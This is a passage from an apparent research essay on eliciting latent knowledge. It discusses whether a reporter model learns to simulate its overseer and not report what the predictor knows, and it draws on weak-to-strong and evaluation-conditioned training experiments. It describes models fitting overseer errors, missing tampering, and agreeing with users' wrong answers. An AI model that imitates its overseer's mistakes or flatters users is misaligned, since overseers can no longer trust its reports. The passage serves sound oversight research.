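Training the reporter together with the predictor also makes it easy for a simulator to reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues think this sharing of weights is almost inevitable.

Shared weights reduce the simulator's length, but they reduce its computation only if the predictor has already computed something the simulator needs. Suppose a guard watches the vault's monitor and will run to the vault if the diamond seems to be missing. To forecast the footage, the predictor must compute what the guard will believe, and a reporter could read that belief from the predictor's internal state. If this lowers the simulation cost from 10^12 operations to 10^10, the crossover in the earlier illustration moves from 10^15 to 10^13.

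A guard who glances at a monitor is much easier to model than an overseer whose helpers use as much computation as 3,000 forecasts. The predictor can't have repeated all of that work within a single forecast, so there is less of it to reuse unless the predictor has found a shortcut. Increasing the overseer's computation could therefore protect against this reuse, as long as the added computation changes the answers.

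Earlier writing on the problem by Christiano and Yudkowsky concentrated on a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues set that case aside in 2021 because a reporter that builds its own model is the harder problem. A method that stops such a reporter from modeling the overseer at all would probably deal with reuse too. The case where the reporter builds its own model is also simpler and more general, since it applies even when the predictor knows nothing about people.

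*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers whether sharing could help the translator instead. A predictor that contains people can't be as simple as a few laws of physics, which seems to weaken one of the report's counterexamples. But a simulator reveals as much as a translator does about how people answer questions, so that part of the predictor gives neither an advantage. For a practical attempt, the report suggests training some reporters on data that the predictor hasn't seen, so that the predictor is less certain what the human evaluators are capable of.

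### Students and supervisors of different strength

Experiments can't yet give an overseer thousands of times the predictor's computation, but they can vary the strength of the model that writes the labels and of the model that learns from them. Burns and colleagues started this work in 2023 by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors, a result the researchers called *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates why this seems odd with a student that has 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70%, and ends up with 75%. The paper attributes the gain to the two models having learned different things.

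In the experiments mentioned earlier, students corrected only some of their supervisors' errors. According to Harris and colleagues, Burns and colleagues also tried training the student on unlabeled text related to the task before it saw the supervisor's answers. This reliably helped the student recover the right answers. One possible explanation is that a student corrects an error when the truth is already a simpler pattern for it than the mistake. If so, it should copy mistakes that are easy to imitate, such as a supervisor's habit of agreeing with the user.

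These experiments measured accuracy, not computation. A typical language model uses the same amount of computation per token regardless of what it has learned. The student would therefore have taken as long to imitate its supervisor as to give the right answer, and a speed penalty would not have favored either one. The supervisors and students in *Great Models Think Alike* are also fairly close in size. The supervisors have 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students have 7 to 9 billion, so a student has at most nine times as many parameters as its supervisor.

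*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives some idea of how long the advantage lasts. It trained students on a teacher's outputs, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper's proposed explanation is that a larger student can represent exactly what the teacher does, and converges on it after seeing the teacher's outputs on enough kinds of text.

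A student that matches its teacher everywhere corresponds to a human simulator. This suggests another reason to use few labels, besides leaving more computation for each. But the analogy is loose, because a teacher's outputs include its mistakes, while a careful overseer labels only scenes that seem clear. If all the labels are correct, adding more doesn't favor the simulator in this way.

The theoretical paper *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training for too long. In its model, a task requires an easy specialized skill and a hard general one. The teacher can learn only the easy skill, while the student already has the hard one from pretraining. The student can learn the easy skill from the teacher's imperfect labels and still keep the hard one, but excessive training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill. Like this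 student, a large predictor has knowledge that its overseer lacks. The paper analyzes whether such knowledge survives training, but not how much computation it takes to report.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) bears more directly on growth. It derives when a student's error can fall at a faster rate than its teacher's, for models that fit a weighted sum of random functions. When most of the teacher's error is variance, meaning error that depends on which training examples the teacher got, a student can always improve the rate. The student can also reduce bias for some combinations of data amount, model size and regularization.

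The more dependable of these two mechanisms reduces variance, so it wouldn't remove a trick that fools the overseer every time. The theory also allows a faster rate only when, roughly, the teacher is "richer" than the student, and an overseer who lacks the predictor's concepts is in the opposite position. Its rates describe error, so they can't be substituted for b or g.

### Telling the model how good its overseer is

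In August 2026, Harris and colleagues used a different approach, called evaluation-conditioned training. They described the evaluator in each training prompt, then asked for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in training. The method is relevant to an overseer who improves over time, because developers could label each batch of answers with how much help the overseer had.

For the political articles described earlier, the researchers generated 3,240 pairs of prompts and wrote each target article from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They also trained a version of the model on prompts that stated a randomly chosen viewpoint instead of the correct one. That version gave even-handed answers to 49.4% of 1,350 new pairs, about the same as with no stated viewpoint and well below the 64.8% with the correct one. The extra text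 alone therefore didn't help. The model that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which could have affected the scores.

The other experiment is more like eliciting knowledge, because the model can presumably do the task. A 7-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the user's answer was wrong, pointing this out earned 1 and agreeing earned s. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

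| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random description | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row obscure differences between training runs. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users. The test was also fairly easy, because honesty already earned more reward than agreement whenever s was below 1. About half of the training range therefore rewarded the behavior that Harris and colleagues wanted at test time, and the model only had to extend the pattern. They did not measure the computation needed to imitate an evaluator or to read the model's own knowledge.

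The Alignment Research Center had considered a version of this idea in its contest. Suppose H(1), H(2) and so on are overseers who think for longer and longer, and eventually get everything right. Developers train on the first N of them and hope the reporter generalizes to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate some later overseer, H(M), who still misses certain kinds of tampering. If simulating H(M) takes less computation than translating the predictor's internal state, a speed penalty favors the simulation.

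Stating which overseer wrote each label, as in evaluation-conditioned training, makes it harder for a reporter to fit all the labels by simulating H(M), because it has to reproduce the earlier overseers' mistakes. But the simplest way to reproduce those mistakes is probably to model how the labels depend on the stated overseer. A reporter that does this may behave badly when asked to predict the labels of an overseer far beyond any in training. For example, it might treat the description of that overseer as an error, since the process that produced its training data could never have included one like it.
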